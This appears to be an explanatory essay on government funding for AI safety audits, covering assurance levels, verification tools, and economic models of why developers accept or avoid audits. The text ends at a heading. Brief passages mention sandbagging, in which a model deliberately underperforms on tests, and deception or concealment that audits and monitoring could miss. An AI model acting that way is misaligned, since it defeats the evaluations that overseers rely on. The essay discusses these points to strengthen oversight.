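# Government-funded verification tools and firms' incentives to adopt AI safety audits

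## What is an AI safety audit, and which parts of it do governments pay for?

An AI safety audit is an independent check of an AI developer's safety claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. When necessary, the auditor sees material that the public does not, such as internal test results or the record of who approved a release. Other industries have used outside checks for decades. Accountants examine the books of listed companies, and independent laboratories test consumer goods. AI safety audits are new and mostly voluntary.

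Governments have begun to fund AI safety auditing. The UK's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) announced an £11 million fund for new ways of checking AI systems, and the UK and the United States both run public institutes that test models before release. Whether such funding can lead a developer to accept an audit depends partly on which part of the audit it pays for.

### One claim, from internal test to outside report

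Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a risk report in February 2026. In one section, it argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published an outside review of that section.

A claim of this kind normally starts with evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any measurement of a model or the organisation behind it, but this section uses the narrower sense to distinguish the test from the audit that draws on it. The developer's staff use the results to argue for the claim, and other staff may review the argument, but the firm is still assessing its own work until an outsider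 reviews it.

METR used non-public materials from Anthropic as well as the public text. It also drew on evidence from its March review of a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that evidence included a version of the sabotage report containing five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR then published two documents, one covering the report under review as METR first received it and the other accounting for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

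Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can trust the stated information or know that the organisation meets a standard. They count a METR review from October 2025 among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels. In that review, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees to examine Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. The review of May 2026 looks similar, so it probably counts as an audit too. Both reviews start from an argument that the developer chose to make, so the reviewers could miss a risk that the developer never raised unless they looked for it.

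Verification means confirming that one specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power behind a model. A verification tool is any software, hardware or procedure that lets an outsider do this. METR's reviews relied mostly on reading documents and asking questions. A tool could have added, for instance, a technical check that the model under review was the one customers were using.

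Certification and accreditation come from older industries, and people often confuse them. Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or person meets a standard. Accreditation is an authorised body's confirmation, after examination, that the organisations doing the testing, inspecting and certifying are competent and impartial. In Britain that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. AI assurance is the broader work of measuring and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust. The UK government found that people could already obtain certificates of competence in AI assurance, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still calling for an accreditation programme for auditors of the most capable models. Without accreditation, readers of an outside review have had to rely on the reviewer's reputation and its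 account of its methods.

### How much an audit can establish

Two audits of the same company can deserve very different degrees of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference explicit. They have a stake in the idea. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit in January 2026 to push for independent audits of AI companies (Fortune, 2026), and three of his co-authors work at METR.

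The levels depend heavily on access. With black-box access, an auditor can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates, given "with very high uncertainty", and the dates are guesses made in January 2026.

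| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What can still escape | Cost | Feasible when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, plus its reasoning traces; a small set of internal documents; written statements from the company | Gaps between paperwork and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
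| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use; interviews across departments | Undisclosed training runs; faults in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
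| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; signed evidence from the hardware; sites and staff at short notice, by several separate teams | Wholly new evasion methods; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level in the table. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says and might conclude, after three weeks of queries, that it found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's own evaluations and checks whether staff followed the release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor watches major training runs and releases as they happen. An AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company is well resourced and will take every chance to cheat. This level is intended for uses such as an agreement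 between the United States and China.

The upper levels also cover the whole company, because an accurate finding about one system can mislead. A developer typically runs many models at once, some of them internal and with wider permissions than the public product, so an auditor who clears the flagship model learns little about the others. The flagship also changes when engineers alter its filters or give it a new tool, so the paper says an audit's conclusions should lapse when the conditions behind them change.

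An AAL grades the audit rather than the company's safety. An auditor could conclude, with high assurance, that a firm's safeguards are very poor, so readers have to look at both the level and the conclusion. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype that combines the two in one rating. Its lowest grade means that the assessor had inadequate access, and if any stage of a system's life gets that grade, the overall rating drops to the same level. A firm therefore gains nothing by withholding its weakest records.

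Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Existing assessments reached AAL-1 at most. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and those with early access rarely got more than a few weeks. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

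Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier exercises. They did so for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an exercise METR tentatively planned to repeat in late 2026. This is progress, but AAL-2 requires months of work across a company's systems and decisions, which better access alone does not provide. The evaluators' own standard is also narrower than AAL-2. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has published voluntary conditions for access to systems, data and documentation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that these conditions do not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system, and describes the scope of AAL-2 and above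 as the most expansive in the literature.

### Testing a model and checking the machines

Verification tools fall into two types, and public funding for one does little for the other. Behavioural tools feed a model inputs and score the outputs. They range from fixed sets of questions to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous or forbidden behaviour. These tests are directly relevant to what a user could get out of the model. Their basic weakness is that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Finally, testing one model cannot reveal a second model that the company has not disclosed.

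Other tools check facts about computing hardware or training, such as how much computing power went into a model, or whether a data centre is running the model that the auditor examined or training a new one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. One such tool is compute accounting, in which the auditor tracks a company's use of computing power to see whether it matches what the company reports and whether enough is unaccounted for to hide a large training run. Another is hardware attestation, in which a chip issues cryptographically signed evidence of its identity, configuration and operating state.

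Confidential computing serves both families. Code runs on private data inside protected hardware, and the other party sees only the result, with proof that the right code ran on the right data. An auditor can then test a model without learning its weights, and the developer never sees the test questions, so it cannot train the model to pass them. OpenMined, a nonprofit, demonstrated this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the trials covered only small systems outside commercial use, and the method needs large gains in efficiency before it can handle the leading models. Harack (2026), who also co-wrote that work, is more optimistic in *AI Verification*, writing that the approach could be applied at scale today. The more cautious view fits the evidence better because, although suitable chips are on sale, nobody in these accounts has run the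 procedure on a leading commercial model.

Existing confidential computing would probably not withstand a determined major power either. Harack sketches a stronger system. While the computation runs, the developer's hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of the data and code. Later, in a secure data centre that both sides oversee, the inspector uses the fingerprint to confirm that the developer has handed over the true records. Checking code that both sides have agreed on then runs on those records and releases only the result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects that developing a scalable system of this type will take a few years of intense effort.

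Developers already need behavioural tests for their own purposes, and these tests make up most of the technical work at AAL-1 and much of it at AAL-2. The industry also built confidential computing for commercial customers. It has less reason to build hardware checks that would satisfy a hostile government, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on tools close to that standard. If private firms underinvest in any of these tools, it will probably be in those hardware checks.

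### What public money can buy

An auditor needs staff, tools and secure facilities. The developer pays a fee, gives up some of its engineers' and managers' time, and risks having its secrets leaked. Assurance providers told the UK government that lack of access to information was a barrier to their work, and the government gave commercial confidentiality as one reason firms withhold it. Public money can help meet these demands in six ways.

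- Research on verification tools lowers the future costs of auditors and developers, once someone has turned the results into working products. Britain's £11 million fund belongs mainly here. By the estimates above, the same sum would cover only a few years of a single engagement at the top levels.
- Free testing software saves whoever runs the test the expense of writing it. That may be an outside auditor, but it may equally be the developer's own staff working in private, so wide use of the software would not show that firms accept audits.
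- A public test institute bears the cost of the testing itself, and the developer gets an outside evaluation without hiring an auditor. The developer still has to provide access and staff time, and an evaluation is narrower than an audit.
- Grants to auditors help with hiring, training and equipment. British assurance firms report trouble finding people who combine technical, legal and governance skills. The developer benefits only if the auditor passes the saving on in a lower fee.
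- Subsidies to audited firms cut the developer's bill directly. Even a subsidy that covered the whole fee would leave the firm with the staff time and the exposure of its secrets.
- Purchases of audited systems lower nobody's costs. They raise the developer's reward, because a firm with an audit can win contracts that a firm without one cannot.

Economists call the first five push funding, because the government pays for work in advance, and the last pull funding, because it pays after the result. Pull funding usually takes the form of a procurement condition, which a supplier must meet to sell to government. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments ask for an audit at a stated level before they buy AI services for fields such as health and defence. They concede that some developers do not sell to government.

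Standards and accreditation support all six. Evaluators and developers mostly work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, so a common standard would save both sides some negotiation. Accreditation mainly helps customers, insurers and ministries decide whether to trust an auditor's report. Some proposals go further and would have government license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. The UK government judged the market too immature for accreditation or for certifying auditors' methods. Certification can be slow (cybersecurity products took six months to a year on average under one international scheme), and it may imply a consensus on methods that does not exist. The UK is starting with the auditors themselves, convening a consortium to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map what information auditors need from the firms they examine.

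All of this spending can influence a developer in two ways. First, it can reduce the fee, the staff time and the risk to secrets enough that a firm accepts an audit it would have refused. Second, it can change whether firms expect audit rules to be enforced. Firms know that a government can announce compulsory audits and later find reasons not to enforce the rule, which economists call a commitment problem, so each firm forms its own estimate of the enforcement probability, *q*. A research grant might make audits much cheaper without changing *q*, while an accreditation office with inspectors on its payroll might raise *q* without reducing any firm's bill.

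## Why would a firm accept an audit that no law requires?

A firm will accept a voluntary audit if it expects to gain more than it spends and risks. Some leading developers have judged limited audits, such as METR's, to be worthwhile, but few firms in the wider AI industry pay for independent checks. The auditor's fee is one reason, but delay and exposure can hurt a firm more, and customers and insurers rarely reward a firm for passing an audit.

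### What the firm gains

A company that buys an AI system usually cannot tell how well it will behave in use. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, express the value of such an uncertain investment with a formula:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here E(X) is the buyer's expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is how strongly the buyer dislikes uncertainty. An audit can raise the risk-adjusted value, RAV, without changing the expected return, by narrowing the range of outcomes the buyer has to plan for. Some AI suppliers already pay to calm buyers' fears. Tomei and colleagues point out that they have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. The formula also suggests that the reward for an audit will be small during a boom, because buyers who are afraid of falling behind act as if λ were low, so a reduction in σ(X) is worth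 little to them.

Brundage and colleagues add that many buyers could rely on one audit instead of each investigating the supplier, which would mostly help companies with little AI expertise. This incentive does not apply to every developer. Their example is Safe Superintelligence Inc., which has few customers to reassure because it does not prioritise selling to businesses or releasing products at all.

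Insurers could also reward an audited firm with a lower premium. Cyber insurers already charge firms with weak security more or refuse to cover them. AI insurance is much less developed. Most policies are "silent" on AI, meaning that they do not mention it, according to *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026). A firm with such a policy probably pays the same premium with or without an audit. But Trout, who works for an AI insurer, as Wahl does, reports that some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks and that start-ups are offering separate cover. A firm that loses its silent cover has more reason to show a new insurer that its systems are safe. However, insurers need reliable measurements before they can price the risk, and those measurements would have to come from the same auditing industry that insurance is supposed to support.

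The effect on liability is harder to predict because courts have not settled what counts as reasonable care in developing or using advanced AI. A firm that followed a recognised audit procedure would have a dated record of its precautions, which could help its defence even without a statute that rewards audits. But if the firm ignored the auditor's findings, a plaintiff could use the record against it.

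An audit may also find faults while they are still cheap to fix. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, cite an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix in the testing phase than in the design phase. That estimate dates from 2010 and concerns ordinary software. The auditor would also have to be present from the start, because one who arrives shortly before release would miss most of the saving. The firm's own testers would have found many of the faults anyway, so the firm gains only from those they would have missed. Outside testers do find some of these, as Brundage and colleagues note that government testers in the UK and the United States found problems that developers then fixed before release.

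Finally, a firm that goes through an audit now will be readier if the law later requires one. AstraZeneca, the drug company that Mökander and Floridi studied, wanted its AI governance to anticipate forthcoming legislation. The approaching audit also led managers to discuss the company's AI principles with their teams and set up procedures they could show the auditors. How much a firm will pay for readiness depends on whether it expects the government to enforce the later rule.

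### What the audit costs

In late 2021, a professional services firm audited AstraZeneca's use of AI against the company's own ethics principles. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly one employee's working year. The auditors reviewed documents and interviewed staff but ran no technical tests on any AI model, and Mökander and Floridi call the exercise relatively light-touch.

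The 2,000 hours also exclude preparation. About four full-time staff coordinated AI governance at AstraZeneca during 2020 and 2021, and a company without that groundwork would have less to show an auditor. The paper discloses that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship. A more important limitation is that AstraZeneca is a drug company. A developer of leading models would also need technical tests, so its staff would probably have to spend more time on an audit of similar breadth.

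Published cost estimates vary widely because they cover different things. In 2021, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, the European Commission estimated that certifying an AI system under it would cost €16,800–€23,000 on average, or about 10–14% of the system's development cost. These figures imply a development cost of around €165,000, so the estimate describes a small commercial product and is little guide to what a frontier developer would pay. Critics also thought the estimate was too low, partly because it left out long-term effects such as reduced investment in AI research.

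*Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) that drew on public comments, includes a higher estimate. The technology arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". A group working on certification replied that audits cost little compared with developing the system. Both could be right, since a minor expense for a large developer could be a serious burden for a start-up. The Chamber's figure is also consistent with Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an audit at their lowest level.

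Delay could cost a large developer far more than the audit fee. If a firm holds back a model for 14 weeks while an auditor works, its competitors gain that time. The firm can avoid the delay by releasing the model before the audit, but if the auditor then finds a fault, customers will already be using the model.

An audit also puts the firm's secrets at risk, and the firm may worry about what the auditor will write down. A manager may only suspect that a safeguard is weak, but once an auditor has documented the weakness, the firm has to fix it, disclose it, or risk a court learning that it knew.

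This fear already affects insurance. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an opinion piece in Insurance Thought Leadership by someone who has worked in cyber insurance, says policyholders resist giving insurers internal data because they worry that the insurer will use it against them in a claim dispute. The article adds that it may be "better not to know" for insurers too, because an insurer that scans a client's network, finds a weakness and does nothing about it could face a claim itself.

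### Why demand is weak

In March 2026, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, published a study of why so few organisations seek outside checks. The Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that demand comes from regulation, liability or market expectations. In Wahl's account of the study, none of these is yet strong enough, for five reasons:

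- Many organisations that use AI do not know what could go wrong or how much it could cost them.
- Some understand the risk but do not know that independent assurance services exist.
- Regulation differs between jurisdictions and is still changing, so firms wait to see what they will need.
- Developers worry about the security of their models and documents.
- Developers have their own testing teams and may see little need for another.

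The first two reasons mainly apply to deployers, especially outside finance and healthcare. The leading AI developers already know about the risks and the auditors, so an awareness campaign would do little to change their decisions directly, although it might lead their customers to ask for audits.

In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, Pratt reports a poll from a workshop that the Partnership on AI held in Glasgow with the UK's National Physical Laboratory. Of the attendees, 52% named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in AI assurance. When asked which measures could most usefully increase demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency, such as public registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. Fewer chose insurance or legal protection for assured systems.

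The poll is better evidence of weak demand than of the right remedy. People who attend a workshop on assurance are likely to work in the field, and those who sell it would profit from a law that forces firms to buy it, but they have much less reason to exaggerate how weak demand is. The same caution applies to *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, by the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, in which assurance providers said that regulators could help drive demand.

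Demand is easier to find where mistakes could have severe consequences. Imperial College London found that UK defence and security bodies seek assurance partly for this reason and partly because they need to check suppliers' claims. They often turn to outsiders because they lack the skills themselves. But confusion about what assurance providers offer, barriers to sharing information, tight budgets and slow procurement still limit demand.

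Most AI buyers do not insist on an independent check. Resaro, which sells such checks, argues in *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* that a car dealer who refused to give a car's stopping distance or crash-test rating would lose business immediately, whereas an AI supplier who refuses to give equivalent information "loses nothing". It says this is because the AI market lacks the common tests and independent testing bodies that would let buyers demand better.

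### When silence is safe

According to a well-known argument, firms should lose by staying silent about how safe their products are. Suppose every firm knows how safe its product is and can prove it at no cost. The firm with the safest product will publish its result. Buyers will then assume that the silent firms are worse than average, so the safest of those will publish too. This continues until only the firm with the least safe product has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI, audits would spread without any law requiring them.

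Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* why the process can stop early. In their model, a firm does not know the risk of its product until it pays for a test, and the test costs some firms more than others. Buyers cannot tell whether a silent firm has a bad result or has never tested, so they assume a level of harm between what they would expect from a firm with a bad result and from an untested one. A firm that has tested publishes its result only if it shows less harm than buyers assume.

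A simple illustration shows how much protection this gives. Suppose that expected harm is spread evenly across products on a scale from 0 to 100, and that buyers know what share of firms have tested, *p*. The cut-off between publishing and silence has to equal the average harm among all the silent firms, which works out as:

cut-off = 100 × (1 − √(1 − *p*)) / *p*

If half the firms have tested, the cut-off is about 59. A firm whose product scores 90 can therefore stay silent, and buyers will treat the product as if it scored 59. If only a tenth have tested, the cut-off falls to about 51, barely worse than the average product. It rises to about 76 if nine-tenths have tested and reaches 100 only if all of them have. Silence is therefore safest when few firms test, which leaves firms with poor products under little pressure.

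AI differs from the model in some ways that strengthen the pressure to accept an audit and others that weaken it. Buyers know that the leading developers test their systems internally, so these firms cannot easily claim not to know how safe their systems are. But a developer without an outside audit can publish its own favourable results, and many buyers may accept those instead. Even a developer with a very safe system may refuse an audit for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or meeting a release date, so buyers learn little from a refusal.

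Two of the model's assumptions also fit AI poorly. A firm in the model can prove its result, for instance by having a reputable independent body confirm it, but AI auditing has no established system for accrediting such bodies. In the model, only the buyer is harmed, but if an AI system helps a criminal attack a hospital, most of the victims will be people who never bought it. Buyers therefore have less reason to pay more for a safer system.

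Even when buyers can be sure that a firm is hiding something, they may not be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others trusted silence too much when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. On average, the informed players predicted these reactions accurately, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld.

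Professional buyers should do better than people in an experiment, especially if they compare several suppliers and later learn which systems failed. The car market comes close to meeting the conditions for unravelling because the tests are standard, most manufacturers have results, and a buyer who chooses badly may get hurt. AI buyers have few comparable audits to consult and often hear little about other customers' failures.

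Forcing firms to publish whatever they find could make them test less. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that has to disclose gains this much from testing, before the cost of the test:

E(π(h)) − π(E(h))

Here h is the harm a firm's product causes, and π is the firm's profit when buyers know or assume that level of harm. The expression is the average profit of a firm that tests and publishes, minus the profit of a firm that everyone knows has not tested. When disclosure is voluntary, testing is worth more because the firm can hide a bad result, so more firms test. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, because a duty to publish gives buyers more of the information firms have but can lead firms to gather less of it.

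The result holds if firms are not liable for harm or are liable only when negligent. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Customers then expect full compensation and ignore information about risk, so hiding a bad result wins no extra sales. If the model applies to AI audits, a duty to publish every voluntary audit would lead some firms to avoid audits. A government could prevent this by requiring the audit as well as its publication.

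### The firm's decision in numbers

These gains and costs can be combined into one condition. A firm accepts an audit if:

sales gain + liability and insurance gain + (*q* × penalty) > fee + staff and delay cost + exposure cost

The liability and insurance gain includes losses the firm avoids by finding faults early. The penalty is what the firm would lose, such as through fines or a halt to sales, if it had no audit and the government enforced an announced audit rule. The firm multiplies that loss by *q*, its estimate of the chance of enforcement. The exposure cost covers leaked secrets and the chance that a damaging finding reaches the public or a court.

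Consider an invented developer deciding whether to accept an audit:

| Item | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Sales gain | 3 |
| Liability and insurance gain | 1 |
| Expected penalty avoided (0.2 × 10) | 2 |
| **Total gains** | **6** |
| Fee | 2 |
| Staff and delay cost | 4 |
| Exposure cost | 3 |
| **Total costs** | **9** |

The firm would lose $3 million by accepting the audit, so it declines. Most of the $4 million for staff and delay would probably come from delay, since AstraZeneca's 2,000 hours of staff time would cost only $300,000 even at $150 an hour.

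If nothing else changed, the firm would accept only if it thought enforcement more likely than not (*q* > 0.5), and it currently puts the chance at one in five. The sales and liability gains total $4 million, so the expected penalty would have to exceed the remaining $5 million, which is half of the full penalty.

Customers could also change the result. With *q* still at 0.2, the firm would accept if the sales gain rose above $6 million, twice its present level. That might happen if most competitors had audits and buyers began to avoid firms without one. Brundage and colleagues warn that, until participation is wide, responsible developers bear a cost that their competitors avoid.

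The condition leaves out a firm's option to wait. If a firm could arrange an audit quickly once enforcement looked certain, it could avoid most of the penalty without paying anything today, so it would have less reason to act early. Waiting is riskier if audits take months or if every firm would need an auditor at the same time.

A firm can also reduce its costs by choosing a weaker audit, with a narrow scope, little access and no published findings. Such an audit might still impress customers who cannot tell it from a rigorous one. One commenter told NTIA that market incentives probably favour lax audits, if they have any effect at all. A rise in voluntary audits would therefore not by itself show that developers had accepted serious scrutiny.

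## When do subsidies and free tools change a firm's decision?

A subsidy changes a firm's decision only if it covers the net loss the firm would otherwise take by accepting an audit. The developer in the invented example would lose $3 million, including the auditor's $2 million fee. If the government paid the whole fee, the developer would still lose $1 million, so it would decline the audit.

### Paying the auditor's bill

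When the subsidy covers the fee, the firm's costs fall from $9 million to $7 million, but its gains stay at $6 million, so it still declines. The subsidy does lower the enforcement probability, *q*, at which the firm would accept. Sales and liability gains are $4 million, so the expected penalty now has to exceed $3 million. The full penalty is $10 million, which means *q* has to be above 0.3 instead of 0.5. Each $1 million off the firm's costs lowers the required *q* by 0.1.

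The fee is less than a quarter of what the audit costs this firm. In principle, the government could also compensate it for staff time, delay and exposure. But only the firm knows how much a late release or a leaked method would cost it, and it would have an incentive to exaggerate.

A tool can reduce these costs directly. Suppose that a secure testing tool, like the one OpenMined demonstrated with Anthropic, let the auditor work without seeing the firm's secrets and so cut the exposure cost from $3 million to $1 million. The tool alone would save the firm as much as the fee subsidy does. With both, the firm would accept even at its present *q* of 0.2:

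| What the government provides | Firm's remaining costs ($ million) | *q* must exceed | Does the firm accept at *q* = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0.5 | No |
| The whole fee | 7 | 0.3 | No |
| The secure testing tool | 7 | 0.3 | No |
| The fee and the tool | 5 | 0.1 | Yes |

A fee subsidy also wastes money on firms that would have had an audit anyway. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information without such a subsidy. Suppose the government offers to pay the $2 million fee for any developer, and four accept, including three that would have had an audit anyway. The government then spends $8 million to get one extra audit. Announcing the scheme long in advance may also delay some audits, because a firm that was about to pay for one would have a reason to wait.

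The government could reduce this waste by paying only for audits stronger than those firms already accept, such as AAL-2 where AAL-1 is usual. It could also require firms to publish the findings, so that they could not use the subsidy for a lenient audit. But a stronger audit takes longer and exposes more about the firm, and publication adds to that exposure. A fee subsidy does not reduce the delay or the exposure.

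Free tools waste less public money than subsidies on firms that would have adopted audits anyway, because once a tool exists, another firm can use it at little extra cost to the government. However, the firm may use the tool only in private.

### The developer or its customers?

Most companies that use AI pay a developer for access to a model and then adapt it to their business. A government that wants safer products could subsidise either the developer or these companies, the deployers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this choice with one developer and several competing deployers. The analysis covers spending on safety, such as extra training data to make a chatbot refuse bad requests, but not whether a firm would agree to an audit.

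Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use the same chatbot. If it gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The firms move in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to pay for.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
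4. The deployers choose how much to produce and compete for customers.

In the main version of the model, the developer loses nothing directly when the chatbot misbehaves. It gains from safety only because deployers will pay more for a safer AI model. But by the time they bargain, the developer has already spent the money on safety and cannot get it back, so the deployers do not have to repay it in full. Economists call this a hold-up problem. If the developer charges a flat subscription, it pays the whole cost of safety but keeps only a share φ of the benefit, where φ is its bargaining power on a scale from 0 to 1.

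The effect can be large. A deployer's effective amount of safety data is:

k + n^ρ

Here k is the data the deployer adds and n is the developer's data. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general data suits a particular business less well than the deployer's own. As long as deployers still add some data themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer supplies this fraction of the amount that would be best for the industry:

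φ^(1 / (1 − ρ))

If φ and ρ are both 0.5, the developer supplies about a quarter of the best amount. The deployers would gain as a group by paying for more, but each negotiates alone, so none of them offers to.

In Tsoy's model, subsidising the developer often fails to make the product safer, even though the developer is where the shortfall is. Each deployer has a target level of safety, the point at which more data would cost it more than it saves, and it adds whatever the developer has not supplied. If the target is 100 and the developer's data is worth 40 to each deployer, each deployer adds 60. If a subsidy raises the developer's contribution to 60, each deployer cuts its own to 40, and the product is as safe as before. The subsidy does save money, because the developer does once what every deployer would otherwise repeat, and the government could recover some of its spending by taxing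 the firms that benefit. But to make the product safer, the government has to subsidise the deployers, which raises their target.

The answer reverses if the deployers add no safety of their own. All the safety then comes from the developer, so a subsidy to the developer raises total safety.

Upstream audits have a similar limitation. If a regulator audits the developer's model against a minimum standard below the deployers' target, the developer does more safety work, the deployers do less, and total safety stays the same. A minimum standard for the finished product raises safety whenever it is above the level deployers would have chosen. Fines for accidents also raise safety, because they make each accident more expensive. Fines reduce profits, and so can strict standards, which may lead deployers to give up the model or the developer to leave the market. Subsidies raise both safety and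 profits, but taxpayers pay for them.

This comparison is too favourable to audits and fines. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with well-designed audits and fines large enough to make firms comply. That is equivalent to setting *q* to 1 in the invented example, where the developer puts it at 0.2. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer as firms collect more safety data. The model therefore has little bearing on audits of whether an AI system could help someone build a weapon, where the case for public involvement is strongest.

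The logic may still apply to audits. One audit of a developer's model could serve all of its customers, but the developer would probably recover only part of the cost from them. Few customers pay for their own independent checks, so a subsidised audit of the developer would have few to replace. On this reasoning, a government that funds audits should start with developers.

### When firms buy the appearance of auditability

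Paying a firm to make its systems easier to check will not necessarily make them safer. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that makes two separate choices. It chooses its auditability, meaning how easily others can check the system, and its mitigation, meaning how much it does to prevent harm. A deployer then decides whether to buy the system and how closely to monitor it. If the system causes harm, the vendor pays a penalty only when there is evidence that the regulator can act on. Its expected penalty is:

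size of penalty × chance of harm × (evidence from vendor and deployer + independent audit capacity)

Deployers buy only from vendors that reach a minimum level of auditability, called the procurement floor, which might require certain documents or standard test results. The vendor meets the floor to win the sale but goes no further, because more auditability would cost money and produce more evidence against it. Burnat and Davidson call it proxy compliance when the vendor meets the floor but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

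In the model, even if auditability cost the vendor nothing, the vendor would still provide only the minimum, as long as its system could cause harm and the regulator could penalise it. Free testing and documentation software would therefore make the paperwork cheaper without giving the vendor a reason to produce more of it. Making mitigation cheaper, however, would lead the vendor to do more of it.

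Independent audit capacity has a different effect because the vendor cannot reduce it by keeping its records vague. Burnat and Davidson give a worked example in which the chance of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing and the procurement floor is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Setting | Deployer's monitoring | Vendor's mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard; no independent audits | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
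| Switching is easier; no independent audits | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Switching is easier; strong independent audits | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The vendor meets the same minimum standard in all three settings, so a buyer who looked only at the documents couldn't tell them apart. Easier switching helps because a deployer that can leave the vendor has more use for evidence of a fault, so it monitors more. In the last row, the deployer stops monitoring because there is no harm left to find. The independent audits are the main reason for this, and they would eliminate the harm even if switching were hard.

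Audit capacity was set at 1 in the last row, but about 0.42 would have been enough to eliminate harm by itself. With no independent audits, the government would have to raise the procurement floor from 0.2 to about 0.92, close to the top of the scale, to do the same. The penalty multiplies all the evidence, so halving it would raise the audit capacity needed to about 1.02, and with no penalty the audits would achieve nothing.

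These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of real effects. Burnat and Davidson chose the parameters for convenience, and their model has a single vendor that makes its choices once, so it leaves out rivals and reputation. It also assumes that the vendor gains nothing by exceeding the floor. The invented developer, by contrast, would gain $3 million in sales from an audit, and a vendor whose customers paid more for stronger evidence might well exceed the floor. Still, the assumption is reasonable for most of today's market, where few buyers ask for independent checks.

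A firm is therefore most likely to pay only for the appearance of auditability when its customers check little beyond the documents, it controls most of the evidence, and penalties are low compared with the cost of preventing harm. The problem is worse when customers cannot easily switch, although Burnat and Davidson stress that it can occur even when they can.

An audit can make a firm seem rigorous without adding much to the evidence against it. Both the firm and its auditor may benefit from that appearance, and they may negotiate which data the auditor sees and what it may publish. If they do, a subsidy would achieve more by paying instead for evaluators who have their own access to the system and the right to publish what they find.

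### Why tool research needs public money

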